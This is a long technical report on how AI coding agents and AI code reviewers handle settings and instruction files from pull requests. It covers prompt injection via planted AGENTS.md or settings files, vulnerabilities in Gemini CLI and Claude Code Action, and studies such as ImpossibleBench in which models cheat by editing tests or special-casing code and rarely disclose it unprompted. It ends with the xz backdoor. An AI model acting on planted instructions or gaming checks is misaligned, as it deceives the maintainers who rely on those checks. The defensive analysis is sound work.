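Anthropic's guide recommends a different setup for workflows triggered by `pull_request_target` or `workflow_run`, which both give the workflow access to the project's secrets. The workflow checks out only the base branch and Claude reads the proposed changes as a diff through GitHub, so the head branch's files never reach the runner.

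If Claude needs complete files, claude-code-action's recommended setup uses two copies of the repository. The base branch goes at the top of the working directory, where Claude Code looks for its settings, and the pull request's head goes in a subdirectory named `pr-head`. The workflow then gives Claude Code read access to that subdirectory as well.

When the base branch is at the top instead of the head, a file missing from Anthropic's list comes from the maintainers rather than the pull request. In the shop's case, `AGENTS.md` and the formatting script would both be the accepted versions, although neither is on any list.

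Instruction files in the subdirectory may be an exception. If Claude Code treats `pr-head` like any other subdirectory, opening a file there could load the `CLAUDE.md` beside it. mahangu renamed the copies in `.claude-pr/` because of the same problem, which Anthropic's guide doesn't address. The version without local files avoids this risk, which is a good reason to prefer it when a diff is enough.

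GitHub's later change to `actions/checkout` complicates using two copies, because GitHub planned to extend the change to older versions such as the one in Anthropic's example. A project that follows the example for pull requests from forks probably now has to add the `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` input. The word "unsafe" is a fair warning even though Anthropic recommends this layout, because the layout is safe only while no step runs anything from `pr-head`, and a later edit could easily change that.

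This arrangement is less suited to runs that start from a comment. In those runs, the action checks out the pull request's head, so the project depends on the action restoring the agent settings from the base branch.

Projects that use the lower-level component, `claude-code-base-action`, don't get even this protection. It installs Claude Code and runs it with whatever inputs the workflow provides. Anthropic warns that it enforces no trust boundaries, meaning that it neither checks who started the run nor restores any settings. Anthropic makes the workflow's author responsible for ensuring that the directory and the prompt are trustworthy, and directs users to the full action for pull requests from forks and other untrusted material. Because the names are similar, a maintainer who has read that "the Claude action" restores settings may not realise which of the two a workflow uses.

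### OpenAI's action treats instruction files as untrusted input

OpenAI's codex-action, a GitHub component for its coding agent Codex, has a similar purpose. In its security notes, OpenAI tells users that when Codex works on content from a pull request, any `AGENTS.md`, `AGENTS.override.md` or other configured instruction files in that content are untrusted input. OpenAI also lists commit messages, screenshots and text hidden in the pull request's description as untrusted.

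This classification is right, but the notes describe no step that replaces the files, so workflow authors have to act on the warning themselves, for instance by checking out the base branch. By default, only people with write access can start the action, which leaves the same gap as Claude's check. The notes do warn that a maintainer's approval to run Codex on an outsider's material doesn't make the material safe.

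OpenAI focuses more on limiting the damage afterwards. A model with read-only access to files may still manage to read the API key, because the standard GitHub runner lets programs take administrator rights without a password, and an administrator can read other programs' data. OpenAI therefore advises users to remove those rights or run Codex as a user without them.

It also recommends making Codex the last step in a job, because Codex might leave a program running, change another action's code or write to a configuration file that a later step uses with more privileges. A separate job can take the agent's output and continue on a fresh machine. Anthropic's restore doesn't address this problem, since it only corrects the configuration that Claude reads at the start, not anything Claude might change during the run.

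### Gemini CLI and trust in a folder

Google's command-line coding agent, Gemini CLI, had a flaw similar to Claude Code Action's. It asked interactive users whether to trust a folder before loading its settings, but in unattended runs it trusted the folder automatically. According to OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which carries Google's advisory of April 24, hostile environment variables in the project's `.gemini/` directory could therefore run code, for example in a workflow that reviews pull requests from outsiders. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists the flaw as CVE-2026-12537.

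The advisory also covers a flaw in Gemini CLI's `--yolo` mode, which approves the agent's actions without asking. In that mode, Gemini CLI ignored detailed limits on which commands the agent could run, so a prompt injection could run any command even if the project had permitted only one harmless one. A Gemini user with a list like ambient-code's could have wrongly believed it was working.

Google fixed both flaws in version 0.39.1. Unattended runs now load a folder's settings only if the workflow marks the folder as trusted. The GitHub component, `run-gemini-cli`, downloads the latest Gemini CLI by default, so many workflows received the change automatically. Google warned that some workflows would need updating before they could load their project settings again.

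As that warning suggests, the fix is weak because a maintainer whose workflow has stopped behaving as expected can set one variable, `GEMINI_TRUST_WORKSPACE`, and the settings will load again. Google tells users with untrusted inputs to work through its security guidance first, but they also end up setting the variable. The variable does not distinguish a folder that holds the base branch from one that holds the head of a stranger's pull request. Anthropic's restore makes that distinction for the files on its list, while Google's default needs no list because it loads no settings.

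Anthropic also relies on folder trust when Claude Code runs on a developer's own computer. In *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability*, Immersive Labs describes telling Anthropic that settings in a pull request could run code there. Anthropic replied that this was the intended design, because trusting a folder covers whatever the developer later checks out into it, including other branches. A maintainer who doesn't use the GitHub action and checks out Mira's branch in their usual project folder may therefore start Claude Code with her settings. To get the action's protection, the maintainer could keep the base branch checked out and read her changes as a diff.

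Google rated its advisory 10.0, the maximum, while Claude Code Action's is rated 5.3. Part of the gap comes from the second flaw and from the different versions of CVSS. Google also scored its attack as requiring no privileges, while GitHub scored the one on Claude Code Action as requiring some. The scores are a poor guide to which product is safer, because in both cases an unattended agent accepted settings from a folder whose contents an outsider could have written.

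## Exclusions and review rules: which version each scanner and AI reviewer reads

A settings file can also do harm without running anything hostile or exposing a credential. It can make a scanner skip a file or an AI reviewer ignore a kind of problem, so the check passes because the tool looked at less. Mira's one-line exclusion worked this way. Whether a pull request can weaken its own review this way depends on which version of the settings file the tool reads. Vendors of AI reviewers have made opposite choices, and GitHub switched from reading the base branch's version to reading the head branch's in July 2026.

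### Four ways to report less

Excluding a path removes a whole file from the scan. Mira's line in `.semgrepignore` hides the flaw in her export function and any flaw that someone later adds to the same file. Semgrep's command-line summary counts the files skipped because of `.semgrepignore`, but the summary is in the job's log, which a maintainer has little reason to open when the check passes.

A project can also lower a rule's severity or disable the rule. ESLint sets each rule to `off`, `warn` or `error`, and by default only errors make the check fail. If a pull request changes a rule from `error` to `warn`, ESLint still prints the problem, but that problem no longer fails the check. If the pull request sets the rule to `off`, ESLint stops looking for the problem, and its output doesn't mention that the rule is disabled. Either change can affect every file in the project, though the other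 rules keep working.

Allowlists are narrower because they suppress individual findings. Gitleaks, a scanner for leaked passwords and keys, gives each finding an identifier, and a project can list identifiers in `.gitleaksignore` to omit those findings from later reports. Projects need this because test data often contains invented keys that look real. Suppose one of the shop's developers mistakes the real key for its payment service for a test key, commits it, and adds the finding to the list in the same pull request. The key becomes public as soon as the developer pushes the branch, so the missing warning does harm even if nobody merges the change.

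File attributes affect the human reviewer instead of the scanner. If a project marks a file as generated in `.gitattributes`, GitHub collapses it in the diff so reviewers don't have to scroll through thousands of generated lines. Reviewers still see the file's name and can open it with one click, but a hand-written file marked the same way may get no more attention than a generated one. Git itself has a stronger attribute, `-diff`, which makes it treat a file as binary and report only that the two versions differ.

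Semgrep, ESLint, Gitleaks and Git normally read these files from the copy of the project they are run on. In CI, the workflow determines which version that is, and the default under `pull_request` is the simulated merge. A workflow can keep out the pull request author's edits by restoring the base branch's copies before the scan, and Git's `--attr-source` option takes attributes from another commit. GitHub chooses which version it uses to collapse diffs on its website. If a maintainer hasn't tested which one that is, it is safer to assume that a pull request can collapse its own files.

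Toolmakers have known about the problem since at least October 2020, when Mergeable, a bot that checks pull requests against a project's own rules, stopped loading modified configuration files from forks if it classed the files as unsafe.

### Where hosted AI reviewers get their rules

With a hosted reviewer, the vendor usually decides which version applies. On July 17, 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that its AI reviewer, Copilot code review, now takes custom instructions from the head branch instead of the base branch. The change covers `copilot-instructions.md`, path-specific `*.instructions.md` files, `AGENTS.md` and agent skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks. The same update added `CLAUDE.md`, `GEMINI.md` and `REVIEW.md` to the files that Copilot reads.

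GitHub repeats the rule in its documentation and mentions no exception for forks. If there is none, a stranger can write the guidance used to review their own pull request, as the attacker tried to do at ambient-code/platform. Copilot's reviews now run behind a firewall by default, except on self-hosted runners. The firewall limits what a misled reviewer could send out but doesn't stop it from overlooking a flaw.

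A pull request author may be able to weaken a review rule without editing it, by adding a lot of harmless text to the same file. GitHub warns that Copilot may overlook some instructions in a very long file and recommends a maximum of about 1,000 lines.

By default, CodeRabbit uses the `.coderabbit.yaml` in the pull request if a repository member opened it from a branch in the same repository, and the file from the base commit if the pull request comes from a fork. These rules appear in CodeRabbit's fuller instructions. In a short description of the settings file, CodeRabbit says only that it takes the configuration from the branch under review.

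Projects on GitHub have been able to change this default since November 11, according to Releasebot's *CodeRabbit Release Notes*. They can use the latest file from the default branch or name another branch, whose settings a pull request can't override. The default behavior protects a project against strangers, but not against a colleague's mistake or someone using a colleague's account.

A broken settings file can also weaken a review. If CodeRabbit can't parse `.coderabbit.yaml`, it ignores the whole file for that review and falls back on the organisation's central configuration, then the settings on its website, then its own defaults. So a member's typing error can remove all of a project's rules, although the review summary starts with a warning.

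GitLab Duo uses one file to decide which merge requests to review automatically and another to decide what to look for. According to GitLab's *Code Review Flow*, Duo reads the first file, `mr-review-automated-rules.yaml`, only from the default branch. Exclusions in that file stop automatic reviews, but people can still request one manually. The second file is `mr-review-instructions.yaml`, and GitLab's *Customize review instructions for the Agent Platform* doesn't specify which branch Duo reads it from.

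An author can still trigger exclusions read from the default branch, because they can match the name of the source branch, which the author chooses. GitLab's example matches branches whose names begin with `dependabot/`, the prefix used by a bot that updates dependencies. A person who uses that prefix also avoids the automatic review, without changing the accepted rules.

GitLab's review instructions can refer to other files, such as a security checklist. A reference can be a path within the project or a full GitLab address that includes a branch name. The full address is safer because it lets maintainers specify the accepted branch. Duo silently skips a reference it can't resolve, and it works from a summary of the file instead of the exact text. GitLab tells users not to rely on custom instructions for security controls. Duo adds custom instructions to its standard criteria, so removing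 them doesn't remove the standard review.

The evidence for Bugbot, the reviewer from the code-editor company Cursor, is weaker. Cursor's *Bugbot* page describes how the tool finds `.cursor/BUGBOT.md` files but not which branch it takes them from. In *Supports for custom rules in BugBot*, a thread on Cursor's forum, someone asks whether changes to the file must reach main first and is told that they must. A follow-up question about whether "main" meant the default branch has no clear answer.

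Greptile, another AI reviewer, reads `greptile.json` from the source branch, and the file overrides the ordinary settings on Greptile's website. A pull request can therefore exclude its own files, limit the kinds of comment it receives or turn off its automatic review. Rules that an organisation's administrators have marked as enforced take priority over the file, as do settings in a `.greptile/` folder. If that folder is in the same directory as `greptile.json`, Greptile ignores the file.

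Greptile now recommends the folder, which a project can place in any directory, but doesn't say which branch it reads the folder from. A folder can disable rules set higher up or on the website. Combining folders could also loosen a review by accident. Strictness runs from 1, the strictest, to 3, and Greptile uses the highest number when a pull request touches directories with different values. Read literally, this means that one file in a lenient directory gives the whole pull request the lenient setting.

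Baz, a code-review company, converts files such as `AGENTS.md` into stored prompts for its reviewer. It scans pull requests for updates to those files, but doesn't say whether it waits for a merge before storing the new version. Storing it before the merge would be riskier than reading the files afresh for each review, because the stored prompt could also affect other pull requests.

| Reviewer | Settings file | Version read | Source and date |
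|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot code review | `copilot-instructions.md`, `*.instructions.md`, `AGENTS.md`, agent skills | head; base branch until July 2026 | GitHub, July 17, 2026 |
| CodeRabbit, default | `.coderabbit.yaml` | head for a member's branch in the same repository; base commit for a fork | CodeRabbit, undated |
| CodeRabbit, optional | `.coderabbit.yaml` | default branch or a named branch | Releasebot, November 11, 2026 |
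| GitLab Duo | `mr-review-automated-rules.yaml` | default branch | GitLab, undated |
| GitLab Duo | `mr-review-instructions.yaml` | not documented | GitLab, undated |
| Cursor Bugbot | `.cursor/BUGBOT.md` | not documented; main, according to a forum reply | Cursor and *Supports for custom rules in BugBot*, both undated |
| Greptile | `greptile.json` | head | Greptile, undated |
| Greptile | `.greptile/` folder | not documented | Greptile, undated |
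| Baz | `AGENTS.md` and similar files | not documented | Baz, undated |

### How a maintainer can find out what the tool skipped

An exclusion does less harm if the review mentions it. By default, CodeRabbit posts the configuration it used and the files it skipped. A more detailed list, which includes ignored files and suppressed comments, is off by default. Since September 30, CodeRabbit has also listed the guideline files it used. Anyone can type a command in a comment to get the full configuration and the source of each value.

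The settings for these reports are also in `.coderabbit.yaml`, so under the default rule a member's pull request could exclude a file and turn off the notice in the same edit. The edit would still show in the diff. An organisation can stop such an edit from taking effect by setting global overrides, which take priority over every repository's file.

The status on the pull request page is less informative. Where CodeRabbit reports a commit status, it marks the status as successful when the review ends, even if it skipped the review or reached a usage limit. On GitHub, CodeRabbit replaced that status in late October with a check that shows such reviews as skipped or neutral. This is clearer for a person, but GitHub accepts either result for a required check, so requiring the CodeRabbit check doesn't guarantee that CodeRabbit reviewed anything.

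Bugbot can list the rules it used and flag any it shortened or left out, but only if someone asks for a verbose review. It may leave rules out because Cursor limits their combined length to 100,000 characters per review. Greptile can post a comment with the number of files it reviewed, which a maintainer could compare with the number of files changed. If the project turns on Greptile's status check, it replaces that comment. Baz offers no way to see which guideline produced a comment.

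A project can't reliably fill this gap by instructing Copilot to state in its overview comment which rules it applied, because GitHub says custom instructions don't support changes to that comment.

### Trying a rule before adopting it

GitHub says Copilot reads instructions from the head so that teams can test and refine them in a pull request before merging. Teams need this because nobody can predict exactly how a model will respond to a new instruction. GitHub recommends starting with 10 to 20 specific instructions, watching how Copilot applies them to real pull requests, and adding more a few at a time. If teams had to merge each change before testing it, every adjustment would take two pull requests, one to change the instructions and another to test them.

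The Bugbot thread shows the drawback of the opposite choice. A developer edited the rules in a pull request and included obvious problems to see whether Bugbot would catch them. Bugbot found none, and the developer couldn't tell whether the rules were badly written or not in use. Merging an untested rule also exposes the whole team to it. With CodeRabbit's default-branch option, a new configuration reaches every open pull request at its next review, so it can quickly close a gap or spread a badly worded rule.

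Maintainers can test a rule without using it for the review they rely on. When a pull request changes the configuration, a tool could run both *R*(*c*, change) and *R*(*c′*, change), and label the second as a preview. In Mira's case, the maintainer would see both results side by side. The extra review would cost money only for pull requests that touch the configuration. Some differences between two AI reviews would be random, so one pair might not show the effect of a small change in wording.

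CodeRabbit's distinction between members and forks is an easier compromise. It lets members, who are most likely to be improving the rules, test them without letting strangers do the same. It suits a small team whose members trust one another, but it gives up review's protection against a member's own mistakes.

CodeRabbit is stricter about one setting. By default, authors can use its approve and resolve commands on their own pull requests. Since October 1, projects have been able to forbid this, and the configuration in a pull request's branch can't override the ban. The same approach could work for other settings with a clear order from strict to lenient, if the tool used the stricter of the accepted and proposed values. It wouldn't work for prose instructions, because there is no mechanical way to decide which version is stricter.

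### GitLab's review of its own instruction files

GitLab requires a dedicated review for every change under `.ai/`, and it has an additional reason to do so for its "distilled principles", which are short rules that an AI tool derives from GitLab's documentation. After maintainers merge a changed principle, a separate CI job copies it into `mr-review-instructions.yaml` and opens a second merge request. Once maintainers merge the second request, the change affects the comments that Duo posts on every merge request with matching files. GitLab has no gradual rollout for these files.

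The first merge request doesn't edit the file that Duo reads, so a changed principle can't alter Duo's review of the merge request that proposes it. GitLab's stated reason for this arrangement is that neither merge request has to wait for the other to pass CI. The second merge request edits Duo's instructions, but an automated check blocks it if the copied text is out of date with the principles maintainers have accepted.

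Each week, the tool also opens merge requests that update the principles from the documentation. Duo reviews each request, a maintainer works through Duo's findings, and human reviewers then check the new text against its source for missing rules, missing exceptions, and unsupported additions. A missing rule is easy to overlook because later reviews just contain fewer comments, so GitLab records every loss in a single issue to measure how often the tool drops something. If someone pushes a new version of a file after its owner has approved it, GitLab cancels the approval.

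GitLab considers the prompt that generates the principles to be the riskiest file in the directory, because a mistake in it could degrade every principle at the next update. It recommends that maintainers generate a sample on a branch and read the output before merging a new prompt. Merging alone doesn't activate the prompt, because someone must also redeploy the process that uses it. Maintainers can therefore test a proposed prompt while Duo continues to review under the accepted rules.

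## Pull requests written by AI agents that change their own checks

A pull request can weaken its own review without anyone intending harm. Suppose Mira asks a coding agent to get her pull request through the shop's checks. One test requires the export to include cancelled orders, but her function leaves them out. The agent can correct the function. It can also change the test to accept an export without cancelled orders, delete the test, or edit the workflow so that a failing test no longer fails the job. When the `pull_request` event triggers the workflow, GitHub runs the proposed versions of the workflow and tests, so any of these four changes can make the check pass.

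The agent could also leave every check unchanged and add a special case to the function, so that it returns the right answer for the exact orders in the test and a wrong one for other orders. Using the tests and workflow from the base branch would expose the altered checks, but the special case would still pass.

### Upkeep and weakening can look the same

Most edits to a project's checks are probably ordinary upkeep, because workflows, tests and linter settings have to change along with the code.

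| File | Ordinary upkeep | Weakening |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow | use a newer version of Go, or add a test job | let the job pass when its tests fail |
| Test | new expected value after an intended change in behaviour | new expected value that matches a bug |
| Linter settings | skip a generated file | skip a hand-written file that contains an error |

For tests and linter settings, a legitimate edit and one that weakens a check could be identical. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to know whether the project wanted the tested behaviour to change, or whether a program really generated the file that the linter settings exclude. A study that sorts edits by file name can count them but can't show how many weakened a check.

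### How often agents edit CI files

Much of the evidence comes from AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents. Researchers often use a subset of 33,596 from 2,807 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), OpenAI's Codex wrote 21,799 of these, Copilot 4,970, Devin 4,827, Cursor 1,541 and Claude Code 459. These pull requests date from 2025, so they provide little evidence about current models.

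AIDev infers authorship from the traces that agents leave, which *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* lists as bot accounts, labels and commit metadata. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower method, which uses a co-author line in the pull request's description for Claude Code and the start of the branch name for the other agents. Either way, the dataset misses agents that leave no trace. Robbes and colleagues note that some agents have settings that control how their commits identify them.

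*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) reports that 2,383 of the 33,580 pull requests in the subset, about 7%, changed a CI file. CI files accounted for 7,817 of the 711,923 file changes examined, or 1.1%. (The abstract gives 3.25%, but that figure covers all YAML files, including those not used for CI.) Of the CI file changes, 96.77% were to GitHub Actions files.

Maintainers merged 67.77% of the pull requests that changed CI files and 71.80% of the others. The gap probably reflects the mix of agents more than any distrust of CI edits, because the individual agents differ widely:

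| Agent | Merged, with CI changes | Merged, without CI changes |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 77.01% | 82.89% |
| Devin | 63.37% | 52.52% |
| Claude Code | 61.02% | 58.90% |
| Cursor | 60.00% | 65.74% |
| Copilot | 58.67% | 40.92% |

Ghaleb did not compare agents' CI edits with people's, so whether maintainers treat the two differently is unknown. Milanese and colleagues cite earlier work on AIDev that found agents' pull requests were accepted less often than people's overall.

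Agents don't seem to do build, CI and routine maintenance work more often than people do. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025), these tasks made up 20.7% of agents' pull requests and 21.2% of people's. But 85 of 213 agent pull requests (39.9%) had more than one purpose, compared with 12.2% of human ones. A reviewer could more easily miss a weakened check in a pull request that also does several other things.

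Ghaleb also examined 99,930 completed workflow runs. They succeeded 75.59% of the time when the pull request changed a GitHub Actions file and 74.87% when it didn't. Ghaleb takes this as evidence that agents' CI changes are as reliable as their other code. This is weak evidence because if an agent edits a workflow to skip the failing tests, the run counts as a success.

None of these studies reports how often agents edit linter settings. Ghaleb's YAML count may include some linter files, but the paper doesn't list them separately.

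### What agents do to tests

Agents edit tests much more often than CI files. *Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (Haque, Ingale and Csallner, 2026) used the same AIDev subset and found that the share of agent pull requests touching a test file rose from 31% in January 2025 to 52% in July. For most agents, maintainers merged pull requests with and without test changes at similar rates. Devin was the exception, with maintainers merging 44.1% of its pull requests that changed tests and 60.6% of those that didn't.

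Haque and colleagues use "touching" to mean adding or modifying a file. They don't count pull requests that only delete a test file, so the study leaves out the crudest way to remove a failing test. The study found that 59% of Devin's pull requests that began with test changes later changed the same test files again, compared with 4% of Codex's. An agent might have made these later changes to loosen a test until it passed, or a reviewer might have asked for a better test. The researchers could not reliably distinguish agents' later commits from people's.

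Milanese and colleagues provide the best comparison with human work. They collected 114,134 pull requests that maintainers of 391 Java repositories merged between January 2025 and April 2026. Using branch names, labels, and commit authors and co-authors, they identified 18,375 in which agents took part. They treated the other 95,759 as human, though some may contain agent work that left no trace.

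The comparison was between pull requests of similar size within the same repository, because projects that use agents heavily may also have different testing habits. Agents added tests in about 7 to 10 more of every 100 pull requests than people did. They modified existing tests in 5 to 8 fewer of every 100, and deleted tests in 1 to 4 fewer. If agents were routinely removing tests that got in their way, we would expect more deletions.

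Counting deleted tests doesn't show whether the remaining ones have become weaker, so the researchers looked for test methods that had lost all their assertions, the statements that compare a result with the expected one. Without assertions, a test usually fails only if the code crashes. Of the test methods that agents modified, 0.79% had lost all their assertions, compared with 0.49% of those that people modified.

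The higher figure for agents doesn't prove that they weaken tests more often. A few pull requests accounted for many of the cases, and the direction of the difference varied between repositories. Some of the assertions may also have moved into helper methods, which the researchers didn't check.

A changed expected value is harder to detect. The study counts it as one assertion removed and another added, just as it counts a legitimate update. In a typical repository, agents and people removed or rewrote assertions in almost the same share of the tests they modified (14.0% and 13.9%). The sample contains only merged pull requests, so it omits any weakened tests that reviewers rejected. Milanese and colleagues conclude that their data do not show whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do.

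### Experiments with tasks that have no correct solution

An experiment can avoid this uncertainty by using tests that no correct solution can pass. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in two existing sets of programming tasks to contradict the written specification. In one version they changed a single expected value, and in the other they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. A solution can pass only by violating the specification, so the researchers call every pass cheating.

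The tasks were short programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and repairs to real projects with many files from SWE-bench. The researchers told the models to follow the specification, stop if a test was flawed, and leave the tests unchanged. The models could still edit the test files and got up to ten tries, with feedback after each failure.

In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) repeated the short puzzles in November 2026 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the newest models in either experiment. These models had three tries.

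| Experiment | Model | Tasks | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | repairs, one wrong value | 76% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | repairs, conflicting tests | 54% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1 | repairs, conflicting tests | 50% |
| Zhong and colleagues | o3 | repairs, conflicting tests | 49% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5 | puzzles, one wrong value | 2.9% |
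| Ghosh | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | puzzles, one wrong value | 43% (39 of 90) |
| Ghosh | Claude Opus 5.5 | puzzles, one wrong value | 5.6% (5 of 90) |
| Ghosh | Claude Haiku 5.5 | puzzles, one wrong value | 3.3% (2 of 60) |

None of Ghosh's three models passed a puzzle with conflicting tests, which lowers Sonnet's overall rate to 21.7%. The models had different tools and numbers of tries across the experiments, so the table doesn't show that Sonnet 5.5 is more prone to cheating than GPT-5.

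The models also cheated in different ways. On the repairs with conflicting tests, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their cheats. OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods, including special cases and comparisons altered to always report a match. In Ghosh's experiment, every cheat was a special case in the code, and no model left an edited test behind.

How much a project gains by protecting its tests depends on how the agent cheats. In one variant of their experiment, Zhong and colleagues made the tests read-only and restored the originals before scoring, much as a project might restore its tests from the base branch. This worked particularly well against Opus 4.1, which mainly edited tests, but it didn't stop models from writing special cases into their code to pass the tests. Restoring the tests would have stopped none of the cheats that Ghosh found.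 Hiding the tests cut cheating to almost zero in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, but the models then did worse on the ordinary tasks. An open-source project would also find it hard to hide its tests.

GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the puzzles with conflicting tests under a looser prompt, and on 1% under the strict prompt. The models already had strict instructions for the repairs, but an agent that can only report success or keep trying has more reason to alter the check. When the researchers also let the models stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the repairs fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option helped Opus 4.1 much less.

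Ghosh found that adding one sentence to the prompt could also reduce cheating. On the same 60 puzzles, Sonnet 5.5 cheated 22 times without an added sentence. It cheated 8 times when told that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, 6 times when told that a person would review the work, and once when told not to special-case the tests. Sonnet did no worse on the unaltered puzzles.

Maintainers also have a better chance of finding a special case if they require the agent to report what it did. When Ghosh asked for a final report, the models disclosed the special case in all 55 cheats examined. Without that request, Sonnet and Opus mentioned none of their 52. However, a model that discloses a special case today might not do so after different training.

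Other benchmarks show mixed results on reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by exploiting how it is scored. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) examined five sets of agent tasks and found that rates generally rose with successive models before GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. It presents this only as a description of the test results, because the rates also depend on how many loopholes each task contains. Both papers cover other kinds of reward hacking as well as altered tests.

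The high cheating rates in *ImpossibleBench* don't show how often agents cheat in real pull requests, because most real tasks have a correct solution. A real task can still conflict with its test when maintainers change what a function should do but forget to update the test. Editing the test may then be right, so an agent shouldn't always refuse. It should explain the conflict and let a maintainer decide.

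### GitHub's limits on its own agent

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent takes a task from a user and opens a pull request. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, the agent responds only to people with write access and can push only to branches whose names begin with `copilot/`. The project's branch protections and required checks still apply. These limits keep the agent from changing the main branch directly, but it can still propose changes to the checks.

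An app that can write a repository's other files needs a separate GitHub permission to change anything in `.github/workflows`. As with CodeRabbit's app, an agent without that permission could still edit the tests and scripts that a workflow runs. The permission doesn't stop all coding agents from editing workflows, since all five agents in Ghaleb's data changed GitHub Actions files. GitHub tells people reviewing Copilot's work to be especially alert to changes in `.github/workflows`.

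When Copilot pushes to a pull request, GitHub Actions workflows don't run by default until someone inspects the changes and clicks a button to start them. In March 2026, GitHub announced that administrators can turn this requirement off to get test results faster (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*). GitHub warns that unreviewed code might then gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

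This approval mainly protects credentials. A weakened check can still pass after someone approves the pull request, so that person has to look for weakened checks as well as code that might steal a key.

GitHub also limits whose approval counts on Copilot's pull requests. If a project requires approvals, an approval from the person who asked Copilot for the pull request doesn't count, so someone else must approve it before anyone can merge it. Without this rule, one person could have an agent write a change and then supply the only required approval.

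That other reviewer may no longer have to be a person. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) extended automatic Copilot code reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot cloud agent. From September 1, projects can also let Copilot submit approvals that count toward the required number (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). This option is in public preview and off by default.

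It is unclear whether Copilot's approval can count toward the required approvals on a pull request that Copilot wrote. If it can, a project that requires one approval could merge the agent's work without a second person looking at it. Copilot code review also reads its custom instructions from the pull request's head, so an agent that edited `AGENTS.md` would change the guidance for reviewing its own work. A project that turns on Copilot approvals should therefore still require at least one human approval.

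GitHub can apply its special rules only to pull requests it can identify as Copilot's. If Mira has write access, runs Claude Code on her own computer and pushes the result from her account, GitHub treats the pull request as hers. Her workflows start without the extra approval, even if the agent wrote every line. A project can cover both cases by requiring an owner's approval for any change to its workflows, tests and linter settings.

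## The xz backdoor: checker settings changed months before the harmful code

Most of the hostile changes described so far could do damage as soon as someone opened a pull request or posted a comment. An attacker can also use one pull request to change a check's settings and, once the project has accepted them, a second to add harmful code. Something similar happened to xz, a widely used compression library. A co-maintainer switched off part of an automated test in July 2023 and added a backdoor in February 2024. It is less clear whether the first step helped to hide the second.

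### Two years of ordinary work

Linux systems use xz to unpack software packages and often the kernel. Lasse Collin had maintained it for years as an unpaid hobby. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024), someone using the name Jia Tan sent a first, harmless patch in October 2021. Other accounts, probably fake, then complained about Collin's slow pace and urged him to give up some control. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could merge changes directly.

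On February 23, 2024, Jia Tan merged test files containing a hidden backdoor, and published a release with it the next day. The backdoor let the holder of a particular private key run commands on some Linux servers through SSH, the usual program for remote login, without logging in. Andres Freund, a PostgreSQL developer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins had become slow. In one test, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He disclosed the cause on March 29 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). At that point, few distributions had shipped the affected versions outside pre-releases.

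In *Wolves in the Repository*, Przymus and Durieux (2025) count only eight malicious commits in almost three years of contributions, and they know of no attack that used the backdoor.

### The change to OSS-Fuzz

OSS-Fuzz is a Google service that tests important open-source programs by fuzzing, which means feeding them huge numbers of malformed inputs to see whether they misbehave. Each project's settings are in Google's OSS-Fuzz repository, so changing the settings for xz requires a pull request to OSS-Fuzz rather than to xz.

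Jia Tan first changed xz's OSS-Fuzz settings in March 2023, replacing Collin's email address with their own as the primary contact. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, report that Collin approved the change himself. From then on, OSS-Fuzz sent its bug reports about xz to Jia Tan.

In June, a contributor called Hans Jansen supplied patches that used ifunc (GNU indirect function). With ifunc, a program can contain several versions of the same function, and a small piece of code called a resolver picks one when the program starts. The patches used it to choose the fastest checksum routine for the computer's processor. The backdoor later took control by replacing those resolvers.

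On July 7, about two weeks after xz adopted ifunc, Jia Tan turned it off in the fuzzing builds with pull request 10667 to OSS-Fuzz. Jia Tan's stated reason was that ifunc is incompatible with address sanitizer, which adds memory-error checks to a program. OSS-Fuzz continued to test xz, but the build it tested now differed from the one many users would run.

A bot labelled the pull request "ready to merge". According to Lins and colleagues, the bot checks that the author has contributed to the project and is one of its listed contacts. Jia Tan met the second condition because of the March change. OSS-Fuzz then quickly accepted the pull request. Jonathan Metzman, a Google security engineer, later explained that a project's developers decide which parts of it OSS-Fuzz tests.

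### A genuine technical reason

fw (2023) had reported the incompatibility to the developers of the compiler GCC on June 27, ten days before Jia Tan's change, in *IFUNC resolvers which use __builtin_cpu_supports crash with -fsanitize=address*. According to a note in a code review at FreeBSD, another operating system, the resolver runs before the sanitizer has started, so any checks the sanitizer has added to the resolver crash the program immediately.

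The GCC report doesn't prove that xz's own fuzzing builds crashed, because it concerns resolvers that call one particular function. But a reviewer who looked into the stated reason would have found good support for it. The change could have been honest maintenance, an attacker's preparation, or an attacker's use of a real bug.

### Did the change hide the backdoor?

Analysts disagree about the purpose of the settings change. Boehs (2024), in *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor*, thinks it was a deliberate attempt to mask the later changes. Lins and colleagues also say it helped the backdoor avoid detection. Cox writes that it "may well be innocuous on its own", but notes that it also prepared for the later use of ifunc. All three are inferring a motive, since nobody has published a statement from Jia Tan or a test of what the fuzzers would have found.

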